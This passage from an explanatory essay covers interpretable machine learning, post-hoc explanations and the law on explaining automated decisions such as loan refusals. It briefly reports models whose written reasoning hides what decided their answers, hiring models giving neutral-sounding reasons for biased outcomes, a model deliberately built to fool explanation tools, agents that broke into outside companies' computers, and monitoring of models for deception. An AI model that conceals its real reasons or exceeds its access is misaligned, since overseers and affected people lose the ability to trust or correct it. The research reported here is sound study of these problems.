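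A developer can't easily tell in advance which readable method to use. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, additive models called explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short equations usually did best. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as default or repay, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics hardly helped to predict which would be. Methods that allow only very short models also took much longer to train. Since the best method varies, a bank that buys a black box after one readable model does poorly may have given up on readable models too soon.

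The most accurate systems often combine several models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found this in *TabArena*, using 51 datasets they chose by hand from 1,053. A bank that wants the last small gain in accuracy would have to give up a model that people can understand, at least on similar data.

Understandable models may give up little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque combinations of models were only a little more accurate than readable models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. A lender might accept that loss of predictive power where a cancer clinic might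 not.

Even when a model is too long for anyone to read, each of its decisions can have a short, true explanation. Rudin describes a lender whose model contains hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. One might be "credit history too short and at least one bad past trade". To explain a refusal accurately, the lender only has to show the applicant the condition she met.

### Images and language

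Rudin's argument depends on inputs that are meaningful on their own, which single pixels are not. A skin cancer scorecard that assigned points to each pixel would be useless, even if printed in full.

Rudin thinks image models can be interpretable in a different way. Chen, Li and colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might match a bird's head and throat to those of a clay-colored sparrow, then add up the similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterward.

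But a neural network still measures the similarity, so a user can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether colour, shape or lighting made them similar. With the rule list, a person can work out every result by hand. Rudin keeps most of the accuracy here by accepting a weaker kind of interpretability.

Her paper doesn't discuss language models. Nobody has a readable model that can summarize a doctor's notes or answer an open question, and it is hard to imagine what one would look like. The effect of a word depends on the words around it, so a model that assigned a fixed number of points to "cancer" would treat "has cancer" and "no sign of cancer" alike.

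### Explaining one result with Shapley values

An institution that already has a black-box model can use a post-hoc explanation. One popular method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method divides the difference between an applicant's predicted result and the average prediction among the facts about that applicant.

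Suppose the bank's network used only two facts about the car buyer, her eight months in the job and her down payment of a quarter of the price. To see what the network does without one of them, the software replaces that fact with other applicants' values, runs the network each time and averages the results. Say it gets these figures:

| Facts set to her values | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
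| Neither | 8% |
| Time in job | 14% |
| Down payment | 7% |
| Both | 12% |

If the software adds time in job first, the risk rises by 6 points, from 8% to 14%. Adding the down payment then lowers it by 2, to 12%. In the other order, the down payment lowers the risk by 1 point, to 7%, and time in job raises it by 5. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

time in job = (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5

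down payment = (−2 − 1)/2 = −1.5

The two values add up to 4 points, the difference between her 12% risk and the average of 8%. The bank could tell her that her short time in the job raised her risk by 5.5 points and her down payment lowered it by 1.5.

She can't use that answer to work out what her risk would be after another sixteen months in the job. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of facts. Thirty facts have more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

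### When the explanation misleads

The method must replace a missing fact with something, and the choice of replacement can change the answer. Suppose a different network predicts 12% for applicants who are new to their jobs and 4% for everyone else. Each applicant's age is an input but has no effect on the prediction. Half the applicants are young and new to their jobs, and the other half are older and have been in theirs for years.

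If the software fills gaps with values from all applicants, it gives a young applicant's time in job 4 points and her age none, which is correct because the network never used her age. But some versions fill gaps only with values from applicants who share the facts already set. Once the software sets her age, everyone left has a short time in the job, so the average prediction is already 12%. Time in job and age then get 2 points each, and the bank appears to be marking her down for being young.

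Because the first version mixes facts from different people, it may test the network on a 19-year-old with twenty years in the same job. The network was never trained on such a person, so its result for her means little.

A dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic cases that Shapley values and a similar method, LIME, create when explaining a model. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that based its decisions about real defendants purely on race but ignored race in the unrealistic cases. The resulting explanations often gave an irrelevant fact as the reason for the model's decisions.

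Different explanation methods can also give conflicting results when everyone is honest. Suppose a network raises an applicant's estimated risk from 4% to 12% if she has a short time in the job, a gap in her work history, or both, and she has both. Fixing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that changes one fact at a time suggests that neither matters. Shapley values, calculated relative to an applicant with neither problem, attribute 4 percentage points to each. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and an applicant who saw only the first would reasonably conclude that her work history was irrelevant.

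Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in 2022, and most had seen different explanation methods give conflicting results. When this happened, they often chose a method they preferred. A bank could likewise choose whichever method makes its model look best.

Rudin objects more generally that if an explanation matched everything the black box did, it could replace the black box. A simple imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and even in the 90% it may use different facts. Her example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in her data, so an imitation could copy most of the model's predictions using race, and a defendant would wrongly hear that the model scored him as high risk because he is Black. This is a problem for Vredenburgh's suggestion of explaining neural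 networks with simpler imitations, because two models can make the same predictions while basing them on different facts.

Explanations of image models have a similar fault. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that affected a result, but they don't show how the network used those parts. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

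This can still help a developer. Some hospital X-rays contain the word "portable", because staff took them with a portable machine, and one network learned to use that word when it looked for pneumonia. A map that highlights a label in the corner would reveal the problem at once, even though it explains nothing about lungs. Post-hoc methods are better at raising suspicions like this than at telling an applicant why the bank refused her. (In the experiments on human oversight, they seldom helped users catch errors either.)

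### Research on what happens inside

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out much larger hopes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wants researchers to develop an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internal activity that would reveal whether it tends to deceive people or seek power, and which weaknesses let users get around its safeguards. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei expected the full scan to take five to ten years to develop, and worried that very powerful AI would arrive sooner.

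A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, and researchers first hoped to find out what each one did. But most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, because the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers now train a second network to break the first one's activity down into patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to something a person can name. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks even a small model may have a billion concepts or more, so the features found could be 3% of the total or less.

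Features affect one another in chains, which researchers call circuits. When someone asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is better evidence than a Shapley value because the researchers identified an intermediate step and showed that changing it changed the answer. But it explains only one short answer. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and people had found only a few, mostly by hand.

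He also describes an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a bad tendency and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of tools for studying the model's internal activity. But the teams knew there was something to find, and people inspecting an ordinary model don't know that.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed direction over the previous year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into components. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why models misbehaved in recent incidents and monitoring their internal activity for signs of trouble. The team has made progress with tools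 that translate this activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems on which they can measure progress.

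Amodei's 2027 goal could still be met despite this change. A medical scan can show a tumour without explaining how the brain works, and a monitor might likewise detect deception in a model that nobody fully understands. Karvonen and Marks similarly reduced bias in hiring models by finding and adjusting one direction in the model's activity. But a monitor that detects deception for Anthropic wouldn't explain why the car buyer got 12%, and she couldn't run one on someone else's model.

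### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can contain useful clues about how the model reached its result, especially on problems it can't solve without writing down the steps. But like the bank chatbot's reply, the text can leave out whatever decided the answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for that answer that almost never mentioned the pattern. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that their hiring models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions.

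The reasoning that models write out is also becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An institution that keeps this reasoning should treat it as a lead to investigate, and shouldn't send it to a rejected applicant as the reason for the decision.

### Which decisions can have a readable model now

Models for lending, bail and many checks on benefit claims can be made understandable. The institution usually has a table of facts that a person can name and verify, and it can count how often its predictions come true. The car buyer's file also contains years of transactions, but the bank's staff could turn those into a few facts, such as how many months she ended overdrawn, and then test whether a model that uses these facts predicts as well as the network.

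A model that people can understand may still perform poorly. Amsterdam's Smart Check, an explainable boosting machine, was no better than caseworkers at finding real problems.

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would bar institutions from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The weaker one would require anyone who introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. The weaker rule looks easier to apply, because nobody has to prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. For it to work, developers would have to try several methods properly, since Billa's results suggest that a single attempt could easily miss a good model.

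With that figure, people could argue about what choosing an understandable model would mean in practice. If the black box is one percentage point more accurate, it makes 1,000 fewer mistakes in 100,000 decisions. Buijsman argues that appeals against loan decisions might correct more mistakes than that. A later appeal is not much use for an urgent diagnosis, though.

Nobody can yet offer an understandable model for reading a scan, transcribing speech or working through a difficult diagnosis from conversation and test results without a large loss of accuracy. Understandable chatbots and coding agents are even further off. Institutions that use these systems have to rely on testing them and, where possible, checking their answers, for example with a laboratory test or a proof checker.

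Some decisions can be split between an opaque model and a simple one. A neural network could read the car buyer's scanned employment letter and enter her time in the job on a form, and the bank could then use the three-factor card to decide the loan. She could check the entry against the letter and the arithmetic against the card without knowing how the network reads handwriting. This works as long as the network supplies facts that she can verify. If the bank had it enter "seems reliable" instead, she could still add up the card as easily, but she couldn't check whether that entry was right.

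## Whether the law can hold anyone accountable

The car buyer's chance of getting an explanation depends partly on where she lives. Suppose she applies to a bank in the European Union in December 2026. The bank runs her file through a network it bought from a developer, the network estimates her risk of default at 12%, and a clerk confirms the refusal. She has several legal claims to an explanation, but the best-known law involved, the EU's AI Act, currently helps her the least.

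### Her claims against the bank

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A bank that makes such decisions must let the customer give her side, challenge the result and have a person review it. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lenders and credit bureaus used to escape these duties by dividing the work. The bureau could say it had only supplied a score, and the lender could say its staff had made the decision. Then someone refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a bureau makes an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on its score (Górski, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence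 in Law*, 2026).

The car buyer's bank runs the model itself, so it will argue that its clerk makes the decisions. If she overrules the model as rarely as the Polish clerks overruled their computer, a court might well conclude that the model makes them.

In 2025 the court said more about what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a commentator's account of the case, the court held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor listing every step of the calculation is enough. The court suggested that a company could tell someone how far different data would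 have changed the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer sees. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure. Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin, where neither he nor the judges saw the formula.

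Since November 20, 2026, she may have a stronger claim under the revised Consumer Credit Directive. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions made entirely by computer, but the directive applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, so it applies despite the clerk's signature. The bank must explain the assessment clearly, let her give her views, and have a person review both the assessment and the refusal if she asks. It must also base the assessment on relevant financial information, which gives her grounds to object if the network scored the wording of her application. However, a directive works through national legislation, so if her country hasn't passed its version, she can't enforce the directive itself against a private bank.

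The GDPR may change as well. The law firm Garrigues noted in July 2026 that a separate package amending it was awaiting final approval.

### What a lawful explanation might leave out

Before the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, courts disagreed about how specific an explanation had to be. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian court that required only the general weight of each factor across all cases. Those weights could mislead the car buyer, because income might have half the weight overall while her time in the job decided her case. The ruling concerns how the company reached its decision about the particular person, so general weights alone would probably no longer be enough.

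Górski thinks even accurate technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a bank complies with the law without telling customers anything they can use. He compares the bank to a judge who relies on an expert witness. The judge can't justify a verdict just by citing the expert's conclusion, and must connect the evidence to the law and the facts. Górski wants the bank to do the same with its score. This requirement is close to the moral right to reasons that Vredenburgh defends.

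Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence would show that the bank was wrong. Their account of a decision, adapted to her case, is that the bank refuses her if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is what the file records about her, p̂ is the model's estimate of her risk, and τ is the 10% limit. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead the bank to reverse its decision by its own standards.

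- The file may be wrong, for example if it lists eight months in her job instead of eight years.
- Other models that fit the old loans equally well may put her risk at 7% or 8%. The bank then has no better reason to believe 12%.
- The file may omit a fact that would change the decision, such as a relative who has agreed to guarantee the loan.

She can use any of this evidence without knowing how the network works. The usual explanations are less useful to her. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. That is odd enough to suggest that the model is wrong about some applicants like her, but her own 12% could still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law already gives people some rights to the more useful evidence. In practice she can ask for her file and add facts to it, but only the bank or the developer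 can fit rival models to the old loans.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, proposes a stricter rule. He would allow fully automated decisions only with interpretable models, and would not automate predictions about people's choices, including whether they will repay a car loan. Many lenders could meet the first requirement, and Górski reports that banks often already prefer simple models. The second would also rule out the three-factor card if nobody reviewed its result. A loan officer who decides without a model also has to guess who will repay, and Douglas doesn't show that the officer's guesses would be fairer.

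### Which parts of the AI Act apply

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's credit as high-risk, along with many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. Its main rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
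|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | Most in force since February 2025, two more since December 2, 2026 |
| Rules for developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Explanations of individual decisions (Article 86) | Apparently in force since August 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14), logs, data quality and accuracy for systems like credit scoring | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
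| The same for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

Article 14 will require developers to design a high-risk system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, resist automation bias, and reverse a result or stop the system. The overseers in most of the experiments failed to do these things. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches, so a bank could comply on paper even if the clerk overseeing its system catches almost none.

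Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The amended timetable, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, so it does not delay Article 86, which is in a later chapter. But the right covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the timetable does postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The Act can therefore be read in two ways. A company could argue that no credit or hiring system is legally high-risk yet, while an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to an annex that already lists these systems.

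Górski thinks this doesn't matter for credit, because Article 86 doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the right, as the credit directive does. It matters more to a rejected job applicant, but even then the article requires little. An employer could answer truthfully that its system ranked her 240th, that the company interviews the top 50, and that a recruiter confirmed the list.

The EU delayed the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards companies need to follow them weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several countries had also not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise high-risk systems.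 It adds that companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough; they only have to "support the development" of that understanding.

The delay could last longer than sixteen months for some systems. If a developer lawfully sells a type of credit model before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It isn't obvious whether refitting the model to new loans counts as a significant change. Developers therefore have a reason to sell early and to describe later changes as small.

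Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendment for the opposite reason. She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the EU should have cut them instead of postponing them. Postponing them seems to leave both sides worse off than a decision would have, since applicants wait for protection and companies still have to prepare for rules that might change again.

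Lenders will also have to assess how their systems affect people's rights, from the same date in 2027. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that the European Commission has issued for EU-funded researchers. The researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, and may not average the ratings. A lender that used this method couldn't offset a serious risk of discrimination with excellent data security.

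### A bank that doesn't know

All these duties fall mainly on the organization that makes the decision, which may not have the evidence. Piernot explains in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a decision often passes through software, models and data from several companies. The company at the end of the chain may record the AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the version of the model, the documents it retrieved or the settings in use.

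Suppose the developer updated the network in January, a month after the refusal. When the car buyer complains in February, the bank runs her file again and gets 9%, which is under its limit. If the bank kept no record of which version it first used, it can't tell whether the update fixed a mistake or made the estimate too low. It can't truthfully explain the 12% either, because it no longer has the model that produced it.

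The court rulings help less here than they seem to. A judge can order the bank to hand over a trade secret it holds, but not a record that nobody kept. After SCHUFA, a person can demand an explanation directly from a credit bureau that scored her, which also built the score. But a developer that sells software for the bank to run on its own computers may never handle her data, in which case the GDPR gives her no right to an explanation from the developer.

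The bank could solve much of this in its purchase contract by requiring the developer to keep every version of the network for several years, give notice of updates and answer questions about disputed results. A large bank can probably get these terms, but a small lender may have to accept the developer's standard contract. The lender would then owe its customers explanations that it has no right to get from the developer. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to build in logging and give deployers instructions for interpreting the results, but those duties have been postponed to 2027.

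### The same refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use a computer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender must state the main reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. It can't just say she failed to reach a qualifying score. This duty is simpler than the European ones, and nobody has to prove that a computer decided alone.

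The reasons can be very brief, however. The official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hadn't lived there long enough. The car buyer's letter might say "length of employment". That would be enough to make her check her file if the clerk had typed eight months instead of eight years, but it wouldn't tell her how long she needs to wait.

Job applicants have no general right to be told why they were rejected, so they have to sue for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers rejected him through Workday's software, once in the middle of the night and within an hour of applying. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination claim, and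 in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't sue over practices that disproportionately harm older people. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. But if the agent theory survives, people could hold a developer responsible for decisions that its customers can't explain. Mobley doesn't need to show how the software works if he can show that it rejects older people disproportionately and Workday can't justify this.

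Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions against them and letting them correct their data and ask for human review. Neither version was in effect in December 2026, so the car buyer couldn't have used them.

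California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026, including where the data came from and whether they contain personal information. The company xAI sued to block the law, and a judge refused to suspend it while the case continues. A summary could help a researcher look for the cause of a bias, but the law doesn't cover a network that only scores loans, because that isn't generative AI.

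In 2026, federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of models. They expect banks to test models before use and check them afterwards, but the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new and fast-changing. It covers an ordinary scoring network, but not a language model that reads the car buyer's employment letter or an agent that collects her documents and recommends a refusal. Banks still have general duties to manage risk, but they have no specific guidance for the systems that are least understood.

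A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which federal officials test the most capable AI models before release. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the tests are any good.

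### When nobody can say why

Most of these laws assume that somebody could explain the result if forced to. Two cases can test whether the law can still hold anyone accountable when nobody can. In the first, the car buyer's file is correct and complete, but the developer's engineers can't say why the network gave her 12%. In the second, a hospital's network marks a scan as clear although it shows a tumour that most radiologists would have seen. The patient loses a lung because of the delay, and the engineers can't explain why the network missed the tumour.

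*Strict liability* makes a company pay for harm that its product causes even if it wasn't careless. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from December 9, 2026. The patient still has to show that the network was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed her. A missed tumour doesn't by itself prove a defect, since even a good radiologist can miss one. But a court may order the developer to disclose evidence. It may also presume the defect or its link to the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her claim is likely to be right.

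Making developers pay compensation for errors could make medical AI safer even if nobody can explain how it works. Suppose a network misses 50 tumours a year that it should have caught, each miss costs €200,000 in compensation, and €3 million of extra testing would halve the misses. The testing would save €5 million in compensation, but the developer only has a financial reason to do it if it is the one paying.

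One weakness of the directive is that a developer can escape liability if, when it sold the product, scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. Developers of opaque models will surely try it, but they shouldn't always succeed, because a test can reveal that a network misses a certain kind of tumour long before anyone knows why.

The directive won't help the car buyer, because it covers injury and damage to property or data but not a refused loan. Extending it to her would be hard, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan that the bank didn't make. Even if another lender accepts her and she repays, that doesn't prove the first bank wrong, because 88 of every 100 people with a 12% risk of default repay.

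Shifting the *burden of proof* helps her more, at least if she suspects discrimination. The EU Court of Justice did this in 1989 for a pay system run by people. The Danish company Danfoss paid its staff individual supplements under criteria they couldn't follow, and women earned nearly 7% less than men on average. The court held that when a pay system lacks all transparency and women on average earn less across a fairly large group, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. If the same rule applied to lending, a bank that said nobody could explain its decisions would lose.

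Shifting the burden of proof to the bank seems fair, because the bank chose the network. But the applicant would first need figures on many other applicants, which the bank holds. A gap between groups can also have a lawful cause, such as different incomes. And the rule doesn't help someone the network misjudged for reasons unrelated to a protected trait such as sex or race. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a wider law that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

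An *independent audit* could find that the network overestimates the risk of people who have recently changed jobs, or misses a certain kind of tumour. Auditors can find this by counting the network's errors, without explaining how it produces them. But neither such an audit nor a comprehension audit of the developer's staff can settle whether the bank was wrong about one applicant.

Audit requirements also need enforcement. New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell which of the missing audits were violations, and most may not have been. City officials checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation. State auditors later re-examined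 the same companies and found at least 17.

An investigator can't use logs to explain the error either, but they can help her find out who should answer for it. If the bank's records include the version of the network, the exact inputs and the limit in use, she can rerun the decision. She may find that the developer released a faulty update, or that the bank lowered its limit that week. She can also change one fact at a time, or run the file through other equally accurate models. If most of them put the applicant below 10%, she has one of Freiesleben's grounds for reversal, even though she still doesn't know why the network's result was different.

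Logs are less useful for agents, which may take thousands of steps and choose some of them in ways their written reasoning doesn't reveal. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that developers must not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder for people to scrutinize, and cites agents that broke into outside companies' computers in 2026. A complete record of an agent's actions at least shows what it did, which is enough to make its owner pay for the damage.

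A working appeal is the best remedy for the car buyer. A person who hasn't seen the 12% can assess her file, consider new evidence and decide again without needing to know why the network was wrong. An appeal comes too late for the patient. A second reading of the scan would have helped her only if it had happened before anyone suspected a mistake.

Appeals require staff time that the other methods don't. If a bank refuses 20,000 people a year, a tenth of them appeal and each review takes an hour, it needs 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time employee. A bank can easily afford that. But appeals don't help the other 18,000 people, and experience with health insurers suggests that many people with good cases never appeal. The bank could partly fix this by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

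### Choices behind the number

Some legal scholars worry less about a system's errors than about who decided what it should do. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in 2019 that when a public agency buys a machine-learning system, it often adopts the developer's policy decisions too. The developer chooses what the system is trained to predict and how to balance different kinds of error, and the agency treats these choices as technical details. Officials can then blame the computer for choices they don't want to defend.

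The limit for refusing or investigating someone shows how this works. Let g be what the bank earns on a good loan and L what it loses on a default. It makes money on average from an applicant with risk p only if

(1 − p)g > pL

which means that p must be below g/(g + L). A limit of 10% therefore makes sense if the bank loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, say €9,000 against €1,000. That is a commercial judgement, and the bank can defend it.

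A benefits agency makes a moral judgement when it decides how likely fraud must be before it investigates a family. If it investigates everyone whose estimated chance of fraud is above 20%, it accepts that, among those just above that threshold, it will investigate about four honest families for each one that cheated. Citizens can't debate whether that is acceptable if the minister says only that an advanced system selected the families.

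But the network's complexity does not justify hiding this choice. The agency knows its limit and can publish it, along with what it trained the model to predict and how many honest people it expects to investigate. Freiesleben and colleagues also treat setting the limit as an ethical decision for the decision-maker. A law that required agencies to publish these facts would work even for a model that nobody can explain.

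Human officials hide value choices too, and public administration is already difficult to follow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses this to defend AI in American government. He points out that agencies need experts to handle complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public then struggle to check the experts' work. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said of a dispute over emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A recent change to the limit for fine soot, a single number, took regulators three years and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction.

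Caputo thinks AI could help by summarizing huge records and finding the assumptions a decision depends on, so a judge can question them. He would allow agencies to use AI under three conditions.

- An agency would keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions.
- If an update changed the system so much that it amounted to a new rule, the agency would have to go through the legal process for changing a rule.
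- Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI against set standards, and no longer because of its expertise.

Without the second condition, an agency could change its policy by installing an update. The file would also have helped in several of the failures described earlier. Dutch officials would have had to record nationality as an input, and Houston's school district would have needed test results that it never obtained.

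Deferring to audits is riskier. An audit of 100,000 decisions can show that a system is right 97% of the time, but a court that defers to the audit may be too quick to dismiss an appeal from one of the 3,000 people whose cases the system got wrong. Caputo's argument is strongest for general rules that have no single applicant, such as pollution limits. For decisions about individuals, a good audit should count in the system's favour but shouldn't replace the appeal.

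His proposal also needs officials who can read the files and run the audits. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert staff. If each high-impact system needed just 200 hours of auditing a year, the work would take 89,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time. The government could easily afford them, but it would have to hire the kind of experts it has been letting go.
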